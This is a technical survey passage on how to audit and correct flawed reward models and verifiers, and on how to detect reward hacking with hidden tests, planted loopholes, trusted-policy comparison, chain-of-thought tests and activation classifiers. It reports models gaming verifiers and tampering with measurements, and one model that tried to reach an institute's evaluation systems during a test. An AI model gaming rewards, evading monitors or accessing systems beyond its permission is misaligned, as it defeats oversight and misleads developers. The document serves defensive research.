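Most errors of learned reward models and verifiers affect some responses and not others, so a single check can't settle every case. If a share e of responses is wrong, the chance that n random audits miss every error is (1 − e)ⁿ. To see at least one error with 95% probability therefore takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

audits, rounded up, or roughly 3/e. That is 29 audits for an error rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If 299 audits find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

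The relevant rate is the share of wrong responses among those the verifier accepts, and it depends on both the policy and the verifier. The language-model verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those two rates were the same for every policy, the number of audits needed would grow quickly as the policy improved.

| Correct answers from the policy | Wrong answers among those accepted | Audits to see one |
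|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.6% | 9 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 69 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 742 |

This arithmetic assumes that the audits are correct. A check that wrongly fails 1% of correct responses has a 95% chance of failing at least one response in 299 audits, even if all 299 are correct. Zhang's second collection of tests had this problem, since many of the programs that failed it had no confirmed bugs.

The audited responses must also come from the current policy, because training and selection change how common each error is. In the earlier example, a flaw appeared in 0.1% of a model's responses, but in 63% of the responses selected as the highest-scoring of 1,000. An auditor would need to check 2,995 ordinary responses to be 95% sure of seeing the flaw, but only three of the selected ones.

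A clean audit from before training is therefore weak evidence about the trained policy. If developers check at 20 points during training and want a 95% chance each time of noticing an error that has reached a frequency of 1%, they need 299 new audits at each point, or 5,980 in all.

### Knowing where to look

Targeted audits can find rare errors with fewer checks than random audits if a warning sign is more common in wrong responses than in correct ones. Suppose that 1% of accepted responses are wrong, and that the sign appears in half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. About 9% of the flagged responses are then wrong, so auditing 32 of them gives a 95% chance of finding an error. Random auditing would take 299 checks to reach the same chance.

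The warning sign could be disagreement between judges, or a score that drops after rewording. But an auditor who checks only flagged responses misses the half of the errors that lack the sign. If training penalises only the errors that audits find, the policy can learn to make errors without the sign. Some random audits are still necessary to catch these errors.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses the value of such a sign when only a small share α of prompts is informative. There are two possible worlds, in which opposite actions are right on these hard prompts. People's preferences there favour one action with probability ½ + ε, and on all other prompts they are coin tosses. For any learner that sees n prompts, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

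(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ ≈ 8ε² for small ε

Here γ is the loss from acting as if the wrong world were the true one. Halving the share of hard prompts doubles the number of prompts the learner must see to reach the same bound.

Gaikwad then adds a "calibration oracle", which marks the hard prompts. The learner collects preferences only on those and follows the majority. If 1% of prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, about 150 preferences reduce the expected loss to a twentieth of γ. The learner must still go through about 15,000 prompts to find 150 hard ones, so the oracle reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of prompts searched. If the oracle recognises only half the hard prompts, the learner must go through twice as many.

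The oracle identifies which cases to ask about but doesn't give the right answers. Under Gaikwad's definition, the labels favour the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. Taken literally, this would make the labels identical in both worlds, and no number of them would help. The proof works if the labels favour the better action in both worlds. Targeting the hard cases therefore helps only if the labels for them are better than chance. Gaikwad's working paper proposes experiments but reports no results.

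### How many labels an AI judge can save

Developers might hope to stretch a few expert labels by combining them with many cheap verdicts from an AI judge. The standard method lets the judge score a large set of responses, then uses the expert labels to estimate and subtract the judge's average error:

estimate = judge's average score + average of (expert label − judge's score)

The second average covers only the responses that experts have labelled. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but its precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

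1 / (1 − ρ²)

They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge can therefore save at most half the expert labels.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. The uncorrected verdicts would give an accuracy estimate of 82%. Here ρ² is 0.39, so with the correction, 1,000 expert labels give an estimate about as precise as 1,640 expert labels would on their own. If the judge made half as many mistakes as the model, the general limit on this gain would rise from a factor of two to a factor of four.

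A weak judge can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and two better models get those same questions right, plus enough others to score 85% and 95% overall. The judge marks an answer as a mistake whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong, so it gives the weaker model 95% and the stronger one 85%.

Dorner and colleagues measured how much a model judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses. With yes/no verdicts, the reduction was less than twofold except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU it was often well below twofold. The twofold limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself. It also applies only to estimating a model's average score, not to finding the individual responses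 that the judge wrongly accepted.

### Correcting training with audits

Audits can also change what a policy learns. Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, a method that uses responses from the current policy, the verifier's verdicts on them, and correctness labels for the accepted responses that auditors have checked.

Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. Ordinary training follows g. Let w be the corresponding gradient for the rate of accepted errors, which the method estimates from the audits. Simply subtracting w could harm correct responses too, because the same parameters affect both. The method therefore first removes the part of w that lies along g:

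w⊥ = w − ((w · g) / ‖g‖²) g

The policy's parameters then change in the direction

g − λw⊥

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because w⊥ is at right angles to g, the correction doesn't alter how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Because Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, whatever the correction takes from the accepted errors goes to correct responses.

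In an example with two parameters, let g = (3, 0), w = (1, 1) and λ = 7. The table shows how fast each rate changes, in arbitrary units.

| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Subtracting 7w | −12 | −11 | −1 |
| Subtracting 7w⊥ | +9 | −4 | +13 |

The main theorem gives the condition for accepted errors to fall and correct responses to rise:

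λ‖w⊥‖² > w · g

The left side is how fast the correction reduces accepted errors, and the right side is how fast the verifier's reward increases them. In the example, 7 is greater than 3. If w lies entirely along g, then w⊥ is zero and the correction does nothing.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error the policy might make. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the share of accepted responses that are wrong stays below a limit. As training continues, the starting share affects this limit less, and the limit approaches D/(4λκ). D is the maximum push towards errors from the verifier's reward, and κ measures the correction's strength relative to the share of errors. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the limit approaches 5%.

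Auditing every accepted response takes a lot of work, but a random sample can also give an estimate of w that is right on average. If auditors check a quarter of the accepted responses, each error they find counts four times. Every accepted response must have some chance of being audited, and small chances make the estimate noisy. The sample must also be recent, since a direction that reduces errors under one policy may increase them under a later one.

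Moya and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices among 48 responses per prompt, starting with equal shares of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. With a small neural network as the policy, the projected correction raised correctness and reduced accepted errors. Subtracting w without the projection initially reduced correctness as well as accepted errors. When auditors could see only a small, fixed part of the accepted errors, many remained, but wider coverage reduced them to nearly zero.

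They then returned to the digit-replacement task. The results are averages over five runs of 320 training responses each.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
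| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 292.6 for auditing all of them. The correction worked about as well in the end without the projection, so most of the benefit came from the audits. The projection mainly sped up learning. With full auditing, 85.0% of responses were correct after five of the 20 rounds with the projection, and 65.6% without it.

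This test was favourable because the model had only half a billion parameters and made one kind of error, and a program could supply the right label for any response. Developers who could audit every response this easily could reward correctness directly. The experiment with partial audits is more relevant, but it used only 72 audits because the runs were so short. At the same ratio, a run with a million responses would need 225,000.

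### Trusted checks for language models

Many mathematics problems have an answer key, which gives the true reward for a final answer unless the key is wrong or the answer is matched to it incorrectly. Developers can use these problems to measure how often a learned judge is wrong. But the judge's error rate may be different for essays or advice, where developers rely on learned judges because no key exists.

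For programs, developers can hold back tests that the policy never trains against, but someone still has to confirm which failures are real bugs.

Other responses need expert review. A single expert's opinion can be a poor trusted check, because experts often disagree at first, as they did in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. Discussion settles many of these disagreements, but each audit then takes more expert time. Reviewers also need enough time and information so that the response doesn't mislead them.

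A few expert labels can at least test a specific suspicion about a judge. Any correction for a judge's bias toward certain presentation features depends on an assumption, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses trusted labels to test that assumption for each combination of judge, presentation feature and task.

Each judge needs to be tested separately because judges differ. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five language models preferred longer answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. A correction based on audits of one judge could therefore make another worse. However, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems either treat judges' verdicts as the truth or rely on rough corrections, such as combining the results of several prompts.

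Trusted labels can also correct a judge's overall results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts a model's average score for how often the judge accepts correct responses and rejects wrong ones. The adjustment doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

Cases are hardest when nobody can supply a trusted label. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four data sets to test whether checks on easy cases can carry over to such cases. Each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some examples, known to be trusted, the measurements are always right. In the rest, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome did not occur, and the detection method is not given the correct labels.

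| Data set | Trusted examples | A false success |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Programs with simple actions | The program removes the diamond but alters the checks for it |
| Generated stories | Simply written stories about an AI system with a profit target | The system plans to forge a bank's website |
| Text properties | Texts edited under a limited set of rules | Another rule adds the features that the checks look for |
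| Function correctness | Functions of up to four lines | A wrong function passes every test |

Roger and colleagues trained small language models to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of using them to tell real successes from false ones. One method learned to recognise examples where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that these show traces of failed tampering. This method did best on the stories, but still much worse than a model trained on the correct labels. On the programming functions, no method made much progress towards matching such a model. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a model trained on the correct labels.

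On the stories, some classifiers trained only on the trusted examples did worse than guessing, tending to rate false successes above real ones. They had learned a pattern that held in the simple stories but reversed in the harder ones.

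## When the form of the feedback error is known

An agent can sometimes do without trusted checks if it knows how errors in its feedback arise. Suppose a verifier makes only random errors, reporting a true reward of 0 as 1 with probability e₀ and a true reward of 1 as 0 with probability e₁. An agent that knows both rates can replace the verdicts with numbers that equal the true reward on average, although it can't tell which verdicts are wrong.

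### Correcting for known flip rates

Let x₁ be the number that replaces an observed reward of 1, and x₀ the number that replaces a 0. They should average 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

(1 − e₁)x₁ + e₁x₀ = 1

e₀x₁ + (1 − e₀)x₀ = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x₁ − x₀ = 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁), and therefore

x₁ = (1 − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

x₀ = −e₀ / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

With e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.1, a pass counts as 1.143 and a fail as −0.286. On average, a right answer then earns 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.

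In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) brought this correction into reinforcement learning from work on mislabelled training data. They proved that Q-learning with the corrected rewards still converges to the optimal policy. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because known flip rates rule out the mirror world.

The correction matters most when episodes vary in length. Suppose a robot can finish a task at once, for a true reward of 1, or idle for ten steps that are each worth 0. With the same flip rates, finishing earns 0.9 on average and idling earns 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the uncorrected rewards favour idling, while the corrected averages are 1 for finishing and 0 for idling.

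The price is extra variance. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)².

| e₀ | e₁ | Value of an observed 1 | Value of an observed 0 | Growth of the sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.14 | −0.29 | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 11 times |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | undefined | – |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −2.00 | 3.00 | 25 times |

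When the two error rates add up to 1, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the verdicts carry no information. When they add up to more than 1, a pass is evidence that the answer is wrong, and the correction penalises it. The agent must know whether the sum is above or below 1, because any record of verdicts that fits a world where both rates are 0.1 also fits one where both are 0.9 and the right and wrong answers are swapped.

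### Noisy verifiers in language-model training

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to language models. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The corrected reward is the observed reward multiplied by 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁) and shifted by a constant, so these two operations cancel the correction. The paper therefore either omits the division or divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

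Without the division, only the multiplier remains, which is 1.43 for rates of 0.2 and 0.1. It increases the reward's influence by the same factor on every prompt, much like a higher learning rate combined with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. Egashira and colleagues describe another such correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues converted the scores of three reward models to pass or fail, measured their flip rates, and used them to train a billion-parameter model.

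| Reward model | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53.0% | 23.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

To measure the rates, they set aside a fifth of the training data and made wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by changing numbers. Reward models may catch these errors more easily than a policy's mistakes, as *RewardBench 2* found for factual errors, so the true rates of accepting wrong answers could be higher.

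Developers can also estimate the error rates during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction that needs only the rate at which a rule-based checker rejects correct answers. It estimates this rate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. The correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when experimenters made the checker reject certain formats, and by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points with real verifiers.

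Researchers disagree about whether uncorrected random errors affect the final result or only delay it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training as a competition between good and bad responses. In this model, the bad responses die out when e₀ + e₁ is below 1 and take over when it is above 1. As long as the sum is below 1, errors affect only how fast the bad responses die out. Their share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier accepts every right answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes rejects one.

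That analysis omits the penalty for moving away from a reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when the penalty is included, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, two small models trained on rewards with injected errors also performed worse than those trained on clean rewards, even with many more responses per prompt.

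### When errors depend on the response

The correction fails if some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others. Suppose a fifth of a policy's wrong answers contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier rejects all the others. An audit would measure e₀ as 0.2, just as if the errors were random. But the corrected reward is 1.143 for a wrong answer with the phrase, while a right answer still averages 1. The correction slightly increases the advantage of cheating, and as the policy learns to use the phrase, the true e₀ rises towards 1.

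A high initial error rate can also be a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, yet one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic almost as usual. When a verifier accepted any answer containing a certain phrase, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases that went with bad answers caused collapse if they were common and disappeared if they were rare.

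Errors can also depend on the question, as when its answer key is wrong. The checker then rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong one every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes. They supplied the exact error rates to the correction that Gupta and Joshi describe, but it did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. That correction and four other modified algorithms ended 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below training on clean data.

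When every key was wrong in this way, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward as on clean data, because the keys rewarded mistakes it already tended to make.

Such errors are common in real data. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Five larger models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals. Knowing the error rates again made no consistent difference.

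### Testing a model of preferences

Errors in preference labels are usually assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and data can contradict this assumption. Suppose people prefer response A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. Adding score differences in the model multiplies the odds, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time.

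If people prefer A to C only 80% of the time, the model is wrong. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the shortfall is about 3.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. With 20, it is only 1.4, too small to reject the model.

A hundred responses to a prompt form 4,950 pairs, but the model has only 99 independent score differences to fit them, so the data can contradict it in many ways. If a data set has just one pair of responses per prompt, no three responses are all compared with one another. Scores can then fit any preference rate exactly, and testing the model requires further assumptions about how scores for different prompts are related.

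Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test for a whole table of comparisons. It estimates how far the observed preference rates are from the nearest table that the model allows. With n items and k comparisons of each pair, the smallest average departure that the test can reliably detect is proportional to

1 / √(nk)

Quadrupling the number of items therefore halves the smallest departure the test can detect, even if k stays the same. Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this rate when every pair has been compared. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to other models in which preferences depend on a difference in scores, so researchers can check which curve fits best.

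A weaker assumption is that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides a test of this condition. If 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C, the preferences satisfy this condition but violate Bradley-Terry.

Language-model judges sometimes violate even the weaker condition by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They were generally more common when the competing models were close in quality, and more common with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found a rate of only 2.0% in one set of labels from GPT-4o. It also found that asking judges to reason before comparing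 two responses made them more accurate but more prone to cycles. These judges are all several generations old.

A failed test doesn't show that any label is wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people may weigh different qualities in different comparisons, and that annotators differ from each other. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B and B to C 99% of the time, and the other half do so 61% of the time. Each group follows Bradley-Terry exactly, and the pooled rate for both pairs is 80%. But the pooled rate for A over C is about 85%, not the 94% that Bradley-Terry predicts from the pooled rates for the other two pairs.

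Passing a test of fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show that the scores measure quality. Suppose raters add a bonus of 1 point for every 100 words. Response A has 100 words and a quality of 1, while response B has 300 words and a quality of 0. With the bonus, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so the raters prefer B 73% of the time. Their choices fit the model perfectly because quality plus the bonus is also a score. More comparisons would make the estimate of this score more precise but wouldn't remove the bonus.

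Designers who knew the size of the length bonus could subtract it. They can't estimate it just by measuring how scores rise with length, because longer answers may also be better. They would need outside information, such as pairs of answers that differ in length but are known to be equally good.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also judge sensibly but see only part of what happened. Suppose a robot can clean up some dirt, hide it under a rug or leave it on the floor. The true return (the total true reward) is C for cleaning, H for hiding and 0 for leaving the dirt. A rater sees only the floor afterwards. If the floor looks clean, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance the robot cleaned up the dirt and a 10% chance the robot hid it.

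If the rater's choices follow Bradley-Terry with expected returns as scores, comparisons between clean-looking and dirty floors reveal the value of

0.9C + 0.1H

Suppose the rater gives a clean-looking floor 0.8. An ordinary reward model would then give 0.8 to every clean-looking floor, so the robot would have no reason to clean up the dirt instead of hiding it. Designers who know the rater's beliefs can write down the equation, but it has more than one solution. Cleaning could be worth 1 and hiding −1, or both could be worth 0.8.

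A different observation can determine both C and H. Suppose that in some episodes the rater notices a lump in the rug and considers cleaning and hiding equally likely. If comparisons give those episodes a value of 0, then 0.5C + 0.5H = 0. Combined with the earlier equation, this gives C = 1 and H = −1, so the designers learn the value of hiding even though the rater never saw it happen.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show for the general case that a known model of the rater's beliefs determines which part of the true return designers can recover. Designers cannot detect any change in the returns that does not affect the rater's expectations. With the first view alone, for example, raising C by 0.1 and lowering H by 0.9 leaves the rater's choices the same.

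The result is correct only if the designers are right about the rater's beliefs. Suppose they assume that a rater who sees the lump gives cleaning a 50% chance, but the rater is less suspicious and gives it 80%. The comparisons will then put those episodes at 0.6. The designers will calculate that C = 0.85 and H = 0.35, and will train the robot to hide dirt rather than leave it in view. The two equations have a solution here even when the assumed beliefs are wrong, so the designers can't detect their mistake by solving them. A third view, in which the rater's beliefs were different again, would provide a check.

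### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Designers who infer a reward from behaviour also need a model of the person. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes what they can learn if the model is correct. In this model, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by βᵗ, where β is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

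Two reward functions produce the same behaviour in this model if and only if they differ by

Φ(s) − β × (average of Φ over the next state)

for some function Φ of the state. Suppose a person can be at home or in a café, with β = 0.9, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(café) = 10. Then these two reward functions are indistinguishable:

| Action | One reward function | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
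| Walk to the café | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the café | 0 | 1 |
| Walk home | 0 | 10 |

Walking to the café gives a reward of −9 under the other function, but the discounted rewards of staying there forever add up to 9. Walking home at the next step instead gives a reward of 10, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting. Every plan that starts at home is therefore worth 0 under both functions.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns the other reward function and then finds the café door locked. It gets a reward of 10 each time it tries to leave and only 1 for sitting down, so it will keep pushing at the door forever.

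The ambiguity disappears if designers know the true reward of one action in every state. Kang first works out the differences between the actions' values from how often the person chooses each one. The known reward then fixes the value of each state, and subtracting the discounted future value from Q leaves the immediate reward. In the example, knowing that staying at home and walking home both have a reward of 0 rules out the other function. Another method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, tries to learn immediate reward and future value separately. Kang shows that it succeeds only under strong conditions, including that rewards depend on the state alone and that actions have predictable results.

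The calculation also requires the right discount factor. Suppose someone who always takes the better option turns down a task that costs 1 today and pays 2 tomorrow. Their discount factor is 0.4, so the payment is worth only 0.8 to them today. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will wrongly conclude that the payment will be worth less than 1.11 to them tomorrow, when it will be worth 2.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that some standard models of the demonstrator are robust to a wrong estimate of how randomly the person chooses. None is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of the person's actions.

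Behaviour in a single environment can't reveal a wrong discount factor in Kang's model. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, the observer can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. The value of every state is then 0, and because the discount factor only multiplies these values, the model reproduces the policy exactly whatever factor the observer assumes.

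## Evidence from outside the reward: behaviour, reasoning and activations

Developers catch models gaming their rewards, often without knowing the right answer to the task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a model a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and this attempt set off a security alert. The alert relied on a rule about which systems a model may access, which nobody could have derived from the model's scores.

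Such successes therefore don't contradict the limits on what a training record can reveal. The record that Moya and colleagues consider contains the responses and the policy's parameters. Anyone who has it can read the reasoning in a response and recompute the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. But the record doesn't show which reasoning or activations go with wrong answers. A detector needs that link from elsewhere, such as a policy that people have checked or examples of known cheating.

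### Hidden tests and planted loopholes

A program that cheats on the visible tests of a programming task should fail hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, compares hidden tests with language-model judges. Its researchers reviewed every flagged case by hand. They reported that some honest programs failed the hidden tests because they didn't handle every case, and that some programs passed without really solving the problem. The researchers assumed that unflagged cases were honest, so they could measure false alarms but could put only a lower limit on how often models cheated.

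UK AISI's monitor for cheating has the same limitation. The institute revised it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one, without the need for a judge. The extra information is the designers' knowledge of where the loopholes are. Detection is reliable for those loopholes, but a model that doesn't use them might still exploit one that nobody planted.

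### Comparison with a trusted policy

When designers don't know what a hack will look like, they can check for unusual behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine misspecified rewards in four simulated environments. Training reduced the true reward in five cases, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. In the traffic simulator, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp, which was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

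Pan and colleagues therefore supplied a trusted policy, which people had verified to be acceptable but not the best possible. Their detectors run an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. One measure of the difference, based on the Hellinger distance, is

½ × sum over actions of (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. The result is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Suppose the trusted policy tightens pandemic restrictions 10% of the time and otherwise leaves them alone, while the unknown policy tightens them 90% of the time. The distance is then 0.4. Another measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two.

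A detector scores a policy by the average or the range of these distances over a run. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Fault in the reward | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
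| Merging traffic: speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed used instead of travel time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck: wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic policy: political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and designers who didn't already know the fault couldn't tell which detector to use. The samples were also small. The pandemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so a score of 45.2% means 19 of 42 pairs.

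These detectors assume that harmful changes move a policy further from the trusted one than good changes do, but any improvement must also change the policy's behaviour. The penalty for moving away from a reference model has the same drawback. A more recent method also uses an earlier policy as its baseline, but compares how much reasoning the policies need rather than which actions they take.

### How much reasoning an answer needed

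Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another language model can check this text for signs of cheating, using written criteria that supply information beyond the reward. Developers must assume that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

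Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a test called TRACE for cases where the reasoning looks sound but the answer came from a loophole. They assume that using a loophole takes less work than solving the task, so a cheating model should be able to earn the reward after only a little of its reasoning. The test has three steps:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points and make the model answer immediately each time.
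2. Find the average reward at each point, using the same verifier as in training.
3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning used, and take the area under the curve as the score.

Suppose the cuts come after each fifth of the reasoning. A model that does not cheat might earn 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.4, while a model that relies on a leaked answer might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at the rest, an average of 0.96. These averages approximate the area. Wang and colleagues flag a response whose score is above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning, which they assume was not cheating.

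Wang and colleagues trained small models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, the prompt contained the right answer, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier also accepted any negative number. They identified hacks by replacing the hint with a wrong one or checking the answer with a sound verifier.

They report F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives approximate scores for a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use answers leaked in the prompt.

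| Task | Language model reading the reasoning | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.7 | Nearly 1.0 |
| Programming | Below 0.1 | 0.6 |

When only part of the mathematics data contained a loophole, TRACE still had an F1 score above 0.8. However, F1 doesn't give the false-alarm rate, and it depends on how common hacks are in the test. A detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses has an F1 of 0.9 if half the responses are hacks, but only 0.15 if 1% are.

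TRACE needs no labelled hacks, and its only rewards come from the faulty verifier. It can still tell hacks from honest work because it assumes that the starting policy is clean and that exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task. If the starting policy already cheats, the threshold rises and the test misses more hacks. Honest models can also score highly if they know the answer early and keep writing. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole. The test is also unsuitable for tasks that need little reasoning, such as multiple-choice questions where the model can guess.

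Reading the model's reasoning worked better when a loophole took some effort to use. When Wang and colleagues replaced a plain hint with a sum that took several steps to work out, the model had to write out the steps, and a 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the hack. Larger monitors generally did better, but hacks by stronger models were harder to detect.

The scores can also help developers find the fault. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model correctly identified the problem number as the loophole. Developers can then remove the leaked answers.

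### Classifiers on activations

A detector can also use a model's activations instead of what the model writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which version was generating the text. The extra information is therefore a pair of models, one known to have learned hacking and one known not to have.

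The classifier estimates the probability of hacking at each token and in several layers of the network. Averaging these estimates gives one score per response, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a hack. Wilhelm and colleagues tested the classifier on unseen versions of the models, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

All these versions learned hacking from the same collection of examples, so the test shows that the classifier works for different amounts of familiar hacking, but not that it would recognise a new kind. The F1 scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, so any error that the classifier shares with GPT-4o counts as a success.

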